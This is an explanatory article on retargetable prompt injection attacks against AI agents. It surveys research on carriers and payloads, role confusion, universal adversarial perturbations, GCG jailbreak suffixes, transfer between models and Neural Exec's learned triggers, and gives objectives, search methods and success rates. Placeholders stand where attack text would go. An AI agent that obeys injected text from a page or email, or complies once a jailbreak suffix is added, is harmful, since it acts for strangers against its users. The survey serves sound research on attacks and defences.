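# Why retargetable attacks on AI agents are harder to defend against than fixed ones

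## Agents, prompt injection and the two parts of an attack

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code interpreter. Because agents read material that strangers wrote, an attacker can place text in it that makes the agent act for the attacker instead of the user. This is called an indirect prompt injection. Many of these attacks have two parts: a payload, which states what the attacker wants, and a carrier, which gets the model to act on the payload. If the same carrier works with many payloads, the attack is retargetable, or modular, and the attacker can pick a new goal without searching for a new carrier. A fixed attack works for only one goal, so each new goal needs a new search.

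### How reading turns into acting

An agent works in a loop. The user sets a task and the model writes a tool call, such as a request to open a page. Ordinary software runs the call, and the result comes back as more text for the model to read before it writes the next call. *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents, writes the context at step t as

H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t−1}, O_{1:t−1}),

which is the user's task, all actions so far and all observations so far. Each new observation joins the history, and the loop ends when the model asks for no further tool call. A web page that the agent opened at step 2 is therefore still in the input at step 7, when the model settles whether to send an email and to whom.

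Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a widely used test environment out of simulated email, banking, travel and chat accounts. In one of its cases, which *AutoPI* (2026) uses as a running example, the user asks the agent to summarize an article that Bob posted and send the summary to Alice. The attacker wants the agent to send Alice a phishing link and has added text to the article's web page. The attacker needs no access to the user's account, because the agent fetches the page at the user's request and already has permission to message Alice.

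Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and classified the ways an attacker can deliver the injected text. The attacker can plant it on a public page, in a social media post or in a code repository and wait for a model to retrieve it, or send it directly in an email that an assistant will process. Greshake and colleagues found that text on a page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat even when human visitors could not see it.

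### One stream of text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email all go into that one sequence. A chat template, a set of formatting rules, joins them and adds markers showing where each message begins and whether it came from the user, a tool or the model (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). The architecture has no other mechanism for keeping the messages separate.

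In a database, a parameterized query fixes in advance which part is data, and the engine never runs that part as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that language models have no equivalent. Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The model processes both the recruiter's request and the hidden line as text from which to predict the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them, and he doubts that the problem will ever be completely fixed.

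Models already receive the information they need to tell who sent a passage, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. Modern templates mark message boundaries with special tokens that nobody can type into a message, so even a very small network could find the true sender by looking back to the last special token and reading the role label next to it. But in ordinary training data the label, formatting and style of a message nearly always agree, so a model can do well in training by relying on any mixture of them, and only an attack reveals which ones it uses. When Edelman and colleagues planted text that imitated a user's message in both wording and formatting, Claude Opus 5 carried out the malicious tasks in 29.7% of cases, compared with 28.6% when the real user asked for the same tasks. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 47.8%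 and 49.8%. Their setup made the attack easier, since the tools passed on every character of the planted text unaltered, but within it these two models gave a stranger's text about as much authority as the user's.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the same failure inside the models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activations which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They then relabeled real users' text as tool output, but in four open-weight models the probes still gave it a 76–88% probability of being user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides the label. Edelman and colleagues find that models use a mixture of content and formatting cues, which differs from model to model. This seems the safer reading because they tested more recent and more varied models. Under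 either reading, a model can mistake text in a web page for a request from the user.

### Carrier and payload

With placeholders in the position of any real wording, an injected web page looks like this:

> ordinary article text … [CARRIER, opening] [PAYLOAD: do ACTION with ITEM] [CARRIER, closing] … ordinary article text

The attacker retargets the attack by rewriting the payload in the middle bracket and leaving the carrier in the outer two unchanged. The payload is usually a plain request that would be unremarkable if the user had typed it. The carrier is harder to write because it has to get the model to treat that request as an instruction to follow.

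Another experiment by Ye and colleagues shows how much an attack's success depends on the carrier. They wrote 212 templates around one fixed command, which told an agent to upload a private file, and ran 1,000 attempts. The agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when the probes rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when they rated it most like user text.

The names for the two parts vary between papers. In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) train carriers meant to work with any payload and call them "execution triggers", a term the US standards institute NIST (2025) has adopted. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) splits an attack into seven components and uses "carrier" differently, for the innocent-looking host document, such as a bug report or a résumé, that contains the malicious text. Two other components, "context-break" and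 "privilege escalation", serve the purpose of an execution trigger. HouYi, an older framework, divides an attack into a Framework that blends in, a Separator that breaks the context and a Disruptor that holds the instruction. Most of this work uses the term "payload". McHugh classifies payloads by intent, because many wordings lead an agent to the same tool call, so a rephrased payload still counts as the same goal.

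Not every attack splits cleanly into these two parts. *AutoPI* generates fixed attacks. It runs a separate search for each pair of user task and attacker's goal, and each result is one short line written for that pair. It may not be possible to replace the goal in such a line with another.

### Success rates and access

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, under a stated rule for counting successes. AgentDojo uses a strict rule, in which code inspects the simulated accounts after each run to check whether, for example, an email was sent. Looser rules can be misleading. Hofer and colleagues used a language model as a judge during their searches and later compared its verdicts with the state of the accounts. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, only 52.3% of the attacks that the judge scored as successes had worked.

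How attempts are counted also affects how dangerous an attack appears. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes try several attacks on a case and count it as a success for the attacker if any of them works. This models an attacker who picks the best attack for each case. Hofer and colleagues report a similar figure, the share of cases in which at least one of four independently optimized attacks works. Against GPT-5, their attacks written for single cases and their reusable ones had almost the same average success rate, 4.5% and 4.7%. But at least one of the four attacks worked in about 14% of cases for the first kind and 30% for the second.

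Attackers also differ in what they know. By NIST's definitions, a white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data, while a black-box attack assumes little or no knowledge, only the ability to send queries and see the answers. Gray-box attacks lie in between. For language models, white-box access in practice means having the weights, which lets the attacker compute how changing each token shifts the output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, counted 37 attack papers up to October 2025, 28 of which assumed only black-box access.

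More access to a model does not guarantee a better attack. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG, a white-box method that swaps tokens using the model's gradients, with TAP, a black-box method in which a second language model drafts injections and revises the promising ones. TAP's reusable attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG's. GCG did about as well when random guesses replaced its gradient signal. White-box access does let an attacker search offline, in private, for as long as it takes. An attacker who experiments on a live system leaves failed attempts in its logs, and David C recommends that defenders look for them.

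### What a new goal costs

Let C be the effort needed to find a carrier and c the effort needed to write a new payload. An attacker with K goals needs a total effort of K × C if every attack is fixed, and C + K × c if one attack is retargetable.

If, as an illustration, C = 200 hours, c = 0.1 hours and K = 100, the fixed attacks take 100 × 200 = 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work. The retargetable attack takes 200 + 100 × 0.1 = 210 hours. It saves no time if the attacker has only one goal (200.1 hours against 200), but each additional goal takes six minutes instead of another 200 hours.

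This comparison flatters the attacker in one respect, because it charges the same C on both sides. A carrier that has to work in many cases should be harder to find than one that has to work once, and the measurements of Hofer and colleagues bear this out:

| Search method | One case, hours per run | Reusable attack, hours per run | Cases at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4 |
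| GCG | 1.5 | 21.9 | about 15 |

The last column is calculated by division and leaves out c. A case is a pair of user task and attacker's goal, and the test set had 80 of them. Running TAP once for each case would take 48 hours in total, compared with 2.4 hours for a reusable attack. With GCG, separate runs would take 120 hours and a reusable attack about 22.

On Qwen3-4B, the reusable attacks were at least as effective as the single-case ones. TAP's reusable attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time, against 44.6% for its single-case attacks, and GCG's succeeded 24.1% of the time, against 23.0%. However, this result depended on a capable attacker. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote the injections instead of GPT-5, the single-case attacks still succeeded 36.6% of the time, but the reusable ones dropped to 10.7%.

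As K grows, the ratio of the total effort for fixed attacks to that for retargetable ones approaches C/c, so the advantage of retargeting depends on how much more effort a search takes than a rewrite. If automated tools cut a fresh search to a few minutes, fixed attacks become nearly as flexible as retargetable ones, and defenders gain little from facing the fixed kind. Reuse also has a drawback for the attacker, because a filter built from known attacks can look for a carrier that never changes.

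### Four ways to be universal

Researchers call an attack universal when it works across a whole set of cases, but the term means little unless they specify the set. For attacks on agents, the cases can vary in four ways: the user's task and the text around the injection, the payload, the place of insertion, and the model. An attack that works across variations in one of these may not work across variations in another.

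Attackers seldom know what the user will ask, so variation in the task and its surroundings is the hardest kind for them to avoid. Hofer and colleagues optimized their reusable attacks on 18 cases from three of AgentDojo's four domains and kept the fourth, travel booking, for testing. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's attacks lost little when they moved to travel. On GPT-5, they held up on new combinations of tasks within the three familiar domains, but their success rate fell to 0% on travel. The same method thus produced attacks that were broadly universal over tasks on Qwen3-4B but universal only within familiar domains on GPT-5.

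An attack can fail even when its carrier works, because the payload requires more than the agent manages to do. Debenedetti and colleagues wrapped all their attack goals in the same generic wording and tested them on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In the chat domain the attacks succeeded 92% of the time, partly, they suggest, because the attacker there controls much of what the tools return. One goal in the travel domain never succeeded. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information, and the agent often did only one of the two.

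In the same tests, injections worked best near the end of a tool's response, with average success of up to 70%. Someone who leaves a comment halfway down a web page can't control how much text follows it, so a carrier that works only in the last lines is less useful than its success rate suggests.

Claims of universality have held up worst across models. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed on. Hofer and colleagues took reusable GCG attacks from Qwen3-4B, where they succeeded 47.5% of the time on a selected set of cases, and ran them unchanged on other models. The success rate was 36.0% on Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family, 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse, has found similar limits. *Investigating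 Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) retested a method whose inventors had reported universal transfer and found that its strings transferred inconsistently to other models. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), strings developed on the more heavily safety-trained Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama.

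An attack sometimes fails to transfer for an obvious reason, such as addressing the model by the wrong name. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested wording that called GPT-4o "Claude", the attack's success rate fell from 45.8% to 23.7%.

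## Universal and transferable perturbations in image and language models

Research on universal attacks began with image classifiers, networks that give each picture a label such as "banana". By 2014 researchers knew that a change too small for a person to notice, called an adversarial perturbation, could make a classifier mislabel a picture. They computed each perturbation for one picture, so a new picture needed a new computation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single perturbation could fool a classifier on most pictures.

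### One perturbation for most images

Let k(x) be the label that the classifier gives to image x, and let v be the perturbation, an array of numbers that the attacker adds to the pixel values. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a v with

‖v‖_p ≤ ξ and P_{x∼μ}( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first condition limits the size of the perturbation. The second requires it to change the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of natural images drawn from the distribution μ. In one of the main tests, no pixel value could change by more than 10, while the largest value in an image averaged about 250.

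The algorithm works through a sample of images one at a time. If the current v already changes an image's label, it moves to the next image. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra push that takes the image across a decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another. It adds this push to v and cuts the sum back to the size limit. It continues until v fools a large enough share of the sample.

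With a sample of 10,000 images, the perturbations changed the labels of 78–94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. Much smaller samples also worked. For the network GoogLeNet, 500 images were enough to fool more than 30% of the new ones, although the classifier had 1,000 labels and the sample could not even include one image of each. The perturbations also worked on networks other than the one they were computed for, though less well:

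| Network used to compute the perturbation | Labels changed on that network | Labels changed on the five others |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

Perturbations computed on the two VGG networks had the lowest success rates on their source models but transferred most reliably to other models. Success on the source model is therefore a poor predictor of how well a perturbation transfers.

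These rates count any change of label. The attacker did not choose the new label, and most perturbed images ended up with one of a few "dominant" labels that the algorithm found automatically. Training on known perturbations helped only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images carrying ten different universal perturbations. A newly computed perturbation still fooled the retrained network 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%. After another round of retraining, the fooling rate was 80.0%.

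### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, stopped trying to hide the perturbation and let the attacker choose the label. They replaced part of the image with a conspicuous sticker. Let A(p, x, l, t) be the image x after the attacker has rotated or scaled the patch p by a transformation t and pasted it at location l. The patch is the solution of

p̂ = arg max_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) ) ],

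where ŷ is the label the attacker wants. Because E averages over images, transformations and locations, the patch cannot depend on one background or position. In a demonstration, the network VGG16 labeled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker on the same table, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues trained some patches on five networks and tested them on the same five. They trained others on four and tested them on the fifth, using 400 random images for each patch size. The patches worked far better than a photograph of a real toaster. But to fool an unseen network reliably, a patch had to be much larger than an attack on one known image and one known network would need. On a third-party phone app, the printed patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

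Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because an image classifier has to give one label even when a scene contains several objects. The classifier therefore learns to pick the most salient object, and a patch can be more salient than any real object.

### Universal triggers in text

An attacker can't nudge a word by a small amount as one can a pixel, so text attacks need a search over discrete tokens. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings, which they called triggers, that cause a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. Their objective has the same form as the patch's:

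arg min_{t_adv} E_{t∼T} [ L( ỹ, f(t_adv; t) ) ].

Here t_adv is the trigger, t an ordinary input, f the model, ỹ the chosen output and L the loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to produce ỹ. The search starts from a repeated filler word. It uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would lower the average loss over a batch of inputs, and keeps the best candidates.

Wallace and colleagues found that adding three words to positive reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the sentence did follow, adding one word cut accuracy from around 90% to under 2%. A third model, which they had not used to find the word, did just as badly. For GPT-2, an early text generator, they found a six-token trigger that led to explicitly racist text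 in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger worked 58% of the time on a version about three times as large.

For the sentence-pair task, Wallace and colleagues traced the effect to the training data, where some words, including the triggers, occur mostly in pairs with one label. Adding the most strongly associated words, without searching for triggers, cut one model's accuracy on the same pairs to under 4%. Models trained on this dataset had learned the same shortcut of predicting the label from these words, which helps explain why one trigger worked on many inputs and several models.

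### Universal jailbreak suffixes

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. They looked for a suffix that an attacker could add to any such request. The paper introduced GCG, the method that Hofer and colleagues later used against agents.

The search does not aim at a particular harmful answer. It minimizes

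L = −log p( x* | request + suffix ),

where x* is an opening in which the model agrees and repeats the request. A model that has begun to agree usually goes on to answer. For a universal suffix, the method sums the gradients and losses over many requests and adds a new request only after the suffix works on the earlier ones.

Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open-weight models. On Llama-2, suffixes optimized for individual requests succeeded only 56% of the time. Optimizing over many requests thus made the attack more effective as well as reusable, as it did in some of Hofer and colleagues' agent experiments.

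They then tried suffixes from open-weight models on commercial ones, with 388 requests:

| What the attacker added | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix, optimized on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix, optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
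| Up to four suffixes, success if any worked | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures from this work, such as 66% for PaLM-2, come from the last row. They measure success when an attacker tries several suffixes on each request, so they are weaker evidence of how well a single string transfers. Zou and colleagues also scored PaLM-2 leniently, sampling eight answers and counting a success if any of them complied.

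### Why one perturbation works on many inputs

Universal perturbations work on new inputs partly because of how they are found. The patch, the triggers and the suffixes are all optimized to minimize a loss averaged or summed over a sample of cases, and the algorithm for images comes close to this by accumulating perturbations from many images. The search rejects changes that help on one input but hurt on the rest. As in ordinary training, a solution that fits a varied sample tends to fit new cases from the same distribution. But averaging can only find a universal perturbation if one exists, which requires the model to be vulnerable in similar ways around different inputs.

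Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether the directions that fool CaffeNet on different images are related. For each image, they computed the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. This perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary at the point it reaches. If these directions were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as a random one that fools the network, with a length of roughly 20,000 in their units, but theirs had a length of 2,000.

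They next collected the directions from many images in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much the directions have in common. The values fell quickly, so most of the directions lay close to a subspace with few dimensions. A random perturbation of length 2,000 fooled the network on 10% of images. A random one of the same length, drawn from a 100-dimensional version of the subspace, fooled it on nearly 38% of images not used in the calculation. The optimized perturbation fooled it on 85%. Shared directions therefore account for a good part of the effect, and choosing the best direction among them adds the rest.

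Jailbreak suffixes seem to have a counterpart in the refusal direction. This is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless prompts:

v_refusal = mean(a | harmful) − mean(a | harmless).

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* defines a suffix's "push" as how much adding it reduces the activations' alignment with v_refusal. Ball, Hasrati and their coauthors generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. Suffixes with a stronger push were more likely to work on new requests. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained under 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others. A successful suffix thus seems to act mainly on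 the model's tendency to refuse and only slightly on the subject of the request, so it can work for many subjects.

Running the search for too long can also make a suffix transfer less well. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on a defense against transferred jailbreaks, reports that suffixes with a high final loss, which had failed by the optimizer's own measure, worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for low-loss suffixes. Zou and colleagues found that transfer to other models improved during the first half of a long run and then declined. The likely reason is overfitting, in which the suffix becomes tuned to details of the examples used in the search.

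*AnchorRep* attributes universality across requests to insufficient safety training rather than to a basic property of these networks. That may be right for refusals, but it can't fully explain universal attacks, because the image classifiers had no safety training and were still vulnerable.

In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) propose a different explanation, that a trigger acts like a vector representing the text it is meant to produce. They took the GPT-2 trigger found by Wallace and colleagues, averaged the model's final-layer representations of its tokens and compared the result with groups of sentences. The trigger was closer to the racist text used to optimize it, and to other racist text, than to sentences on climate change or random subjects.

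This fits the idea of shared directions, since a fixed vector could shift many inputs towards the same region. But the evidence is thin. For the triggers on vaccination and the flat Earth, some of the nearest sentences argued the opposite view, and sometimes the model did too. A trigger that makes racist text likely might also land near racist text in the final layer simply because that layer prepares the next token. The experiment on CaffeNet is more convincing because it used the proposed structure to make new perturbations and then measured whether they worked.

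### Why attacks transfer between models

Zou and colleagues point to an explanation that Ilyas and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2019. Images contain patterns that predict the correct label but can be altered by a small perturbation. Training for accuracy rewards a network for using these patterns, whatever its architecture. Two networks trained separately on similar images will rely on many of the same fragile patterns, and a perturbation that disrupts them in one network will disrupt them in the other.

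If this is right, transfer should rise with the similarity between models, and it did in several experiments. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines networks that store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one also changes others. Correlations in the training data influence how the features are arranged. When these correlations led separately trained models to similar arrangements, 98% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when the arrangement was less constrained and 5% when the data were uncorrelated. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes one perturbation that disrupts many separately trained models of tissue images, and also attributes this to shared representations.

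*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open-weight language models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts. To measure how similar two models are, it listed, for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the 100 others that each model represents most similarly, then calculated the overlap between the two models' lists. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. A prompt's success on the source model also helped predict its success on the target.

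Angell and colleagues then increased the similarity directly by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks developed on the imitator became more effective on the original, which is stronger evidence that similarity helps attacks transfer than a correlation between the two. The result also supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion that suffixes developed on Vicuna may have worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses.

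### When transfer fails

The retest of GCG described earlier is Meade, Patel and Reddy's *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), which they later retitled. They repeated the searches on Vicuna and Guanaco, tried the suffixes on 13 open models, and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers. For three models trained on human or AI preferences between answers, the average increase was zero. Suffixes found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model did not reliably work on the 13-billion-parameter one, or vice versa. Even a search run directly on the larger model raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points.

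These results do not contradict Zou and colleagues' measurements, some of which Meade and colleagues reproduced, including the transfer to GPT-3.5. They do refute the broader claim that GCG reliably finds suffixes that work on most models. The title of Meade and colleagues' paper refers to this universality across models. Universality across requests largely held. On models that had learned to refuse only from example answers, most suffixes optimized on those models also worked on unseen requests from five benchmarks.

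The failed transfer between two Llama-2 models conflicts with the idea that similar models share weaknesses. A weak attack may be part of the explanation, since a suffix that barely works on the model it was optimized for has little effect to transfer. The kind of attack may also matter. Angell and colleagues used a fixed set of 33 strategies, such as role-play and encoded text, which probably depend less on the details of one model than a string optimized token by token does.

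Images used to attack chatbots transfer even less. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 models that accept both pictures and text. They could always find an image that made the attacked model answer many different harmful requests, but it had almost no effect on other models. Optimizing one image against eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, and the image then worked on all eight but not on other models. Images transferred only between nearly identical models. When two models differed only in some extra training data, an image optimized against one raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with roughly 87.5% on the attacked model.

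*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains the contrast with text by where the perturbation is applied. Suppose a network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w turns this into an output. A second network computes the same function with a different representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and a different readout, Qᵀw. If the attacker changes the input x, both outputs change by the same amount because the networks compute the same function. If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). These changes are equal only if the representations happen to be aligned.

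For a random rotation Q in H dimensions, the average harm to the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of the harm to the first. With H = 4,096, a common size for language models, that is about 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a picture given to a vision-language model acts like a change to its representation, because an adapter feeds the picture into a language model built for text. In their experiments, text suffixes optimized on two vision-language models did transfer to others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, with some sign of better transfer between models built on the same language model.

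An attack written on a web page may transfer to an unknown agent because every language model takes text as input. However, transfer is far from assured, given the range from 0 to 100%.

Changing a model can stop attacks from transferring or, in some cases, help them transfer. *Snare* (2026) fine-tunes a model to mislead suffix searches and reports almost no transfer in either direction between the original and fine-tuned versions. An ordinary update, made without that aim, might not have the same effect. In image classifiers, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks transferred poorly between ordinary models but better between models trained to resist perturbations. The training had left different architectures sensitive to the same parts of the input. Among these hardened classifiers, a basic attack transferred about as well as one designed to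 transfer.

### From a built-in target to one the model reads

An adversarial patch can make an image classifier output a chosen label, such as "toaster", across different images, positions and angles, but each patch targets only one label. The target label ŷ is part of the objective used to optimize the patch, so targeting another label requires another search. Covering all 1,000 labels of a standard classifier would take 1,000 searches.

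Wallace and colleagues also attacked reading-comprehension models, which answered a question by selecting words from a paragraph. They placed a trigger in front of the paragraph, consisting of the wrong answer the attacker wanted and optimized words around it. They then replaced that answer, for example with a different city or date, and left the surrounding words alone. The original triggers had succeeded 32–48% of the time on the attacked model. With new answers they succeeded 41–49% of the time, and the rate rose for "why", "when" and "where" questions. The wrong answer worked much less often without the surrounding words.

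This is a small retargetable attack, with a replaceable payload inside a carrier. Its range was probably narrow. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded at least 96% of the time, which suggests the models were picking whatever looked like the right type of answer. Each replacement was also of the right type, a person for a person and a place for a place. The GPT-2 trigger had a similar limit. Subhash and colleagues could redirect its racist output by changing the group named in its last word, but when they tried 100 random words in that position, only five led to problematic text.

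Chatbots that follow instructions allow a much wider variety of payloads. In a jailbreak, the harmful request is the payload and the suffix is the carrier, so the 100 unseen requests that Zou and colleagues tested were 100 new payloads. The suffix did not need to contain any of the goals, because the model took each one from the request.

The same reasoning suggests that an agent will read the attacker's goal from the payload, so the carrier only has to get the agent to obey it. Jailbreaks support this inference only in part, because a jailbreak's request comes from the user, whom the model already tries to help, and the suffix only has to prevent a refusal. An injection's carrier has to make the agent treat a stranger's text as an instruction. A carrier might also overfit to the payloads used in its search, as suffixes can overfit to their original requests. Experiments can test the inference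 by changing the payload while keeping the carrier fixed, including with carriers found by searching over many payloads at once.

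## Learned triggers that work with any payload

In 2024 two research groups searched for carriers while varying the payload, which directly tests the inference from jailbreaks. In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini and colleagues wanted the model to carry out any instruction placed inside the carrier. Three researchers at the Chinese company Tencent wanted the model to copy out any text placed there. Both groups had the weights of the open models they attacked and adapted the GCG search.

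### The goal of Neural Exec

Let α be a payload, such as a request to name five famous paintings, and let Υ(α) be the same payload with carrier text before and after it. Let Σ be an application's prompt, such as an order to summarize a web page, with a slot for outside text. G(·) is the answer the model gives. Pasquini and colleagues look for a carrier Υ with

G( Σ(Υ(α)) ) ≡ G(α) for every payload α and every prompt Σ.

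The right-hand side is the model's answer when it is given the payload directly. The left-hand side is its answer when the payload appears in the middle of a page it should be summarizing. The sign ≡ means that the two answers must be equivalent but need not be identical, since most requests have many acceptable answers. When the condition holds, the model carries out the payload instead of the application's own task. The name comes from exec, a Unix system call that replaces the running program with another one.

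The condition covers two of the four kinds of variation described earlier, the payload and the surrounding text, but it doesn't cover other models. It also doesn't require the model to do anything it would refuse when asked directly. If G(α) is a refusal, a carrier that produces a refusal satisfies the condition. A Neural Exec carrier makes the model treat a stranger's text as a user's request, which the model may still refuse.

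Nobody can check every payload, and the sign ≡ provides no gradient to follow. Pasquini and colleagues therefore maximize an average:

E_{α, Σ, g} [ P( G(α) | Σ(g ← Υ(α)) ) ].

Here P(y | x) is the probability that the model outputs y given x, and g ← Υ(α) means that the wrapped payload is embedded in a passage of ordinary text g. The target is the model's output when given the payload alone. The search changes the carrier's tokens to make that output more likely when the payload is embedded in a prompt.

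In practice they use a weighted sum of the log-likelihoods of the target's tokens, in which token j of n has weight (n − j)². In a 100-token answer, the first token counts nearly a hundred times as much as the 90th. This weighting makes sense because a model that has begun the attacker's answer usually continues it, just as a model that has agreed to a harmful request usually goes on to fulfill it.

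### Why the carrier ends up without a goal

In the adversarial patch, the label "toaster" appeared in every term of the average, so the patch could carry the goal itself. Some attacks on agents keep that form. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a search for one trigger x_trig that minimizes

− Σ_i log p( y_targ | x_pre^i ‖ x_trig ‖ x_post^i ),

where x_pre^i and x_post^i are the text before and after the trigger on page i. The pages vary from term to term but the target y_targ does not. Such an objective rewards a trigger that works on many pages, and it doesn't penalize one that is useless for any other goal.

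In Neural Exec, the target output changes with the payload. Twenty tokens can't hold the answers to tens of thousands of requests, so the model has to get each answer from the payload. The carrier can lower the average loss only by making the model treat the text between the carrier's two halves as an instruction.

The search penalizes carriers that work much better for some payloads than for others. In an invented example, carrier U gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 for one payload and 0.21 for another, while carrier V gives it 0.60 for both. Both carriers average 0.60, but the sum of the logarithms is −1.57 for U and −1.02 for V, so a search that adds up log-likelihoods ranks V higher.

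To get varied payloads, Pasquini and colleagues used about 50,000 instructions from the training data of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, ranging from simple questions to programming tasks. They dropped instructions with answers under 150 characters because such short answers would have given the search little to learn from. Earlier studies of handwritten carriers had tried between two and five payloads.

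They assembled the prompts from interchangeable system prompts, tasks such as translating a text or documenting a piece of code, and ordinary passages, which together allow about a million combinations. Each search step draws a new batch of prompts and payloads and inserts each wrapped payload at a random place in a passage. A token that helps only with recipes, or only in translation prompts, does well in one batch and badly in the next. The search ends when the loss on 100 separate validation cases stops falling, typically after 150 to 250 steps.

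"Tied to no goal" should therefore be read as covering only the kinds of goals in the sample. Alpaca's instructions are requests for text. None involves an agent finding a file, reading an address from it and sending an email there, so a carrier trained on them might or might not work for such a payload.

### Results on payloads the search had not used

Pasquini and colleagues found a separate carrier for each of four open models: Llama-3 8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat 3.5. Each carrier had 15 tokens before the payload and 5 after it, and each search started from random tokens. The carriers succeeded 91% of the time on average when tested on 100 prompts and payloads absent from the training and validation data.

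On every model, the learned carrier was at least twice as successful as the best of 12 handwritten carriers from earlier papers and blog posts. On OpenChat 3.5, which resisted the handwritten carriers unusually well, the improvement over the best of them reached 500%.

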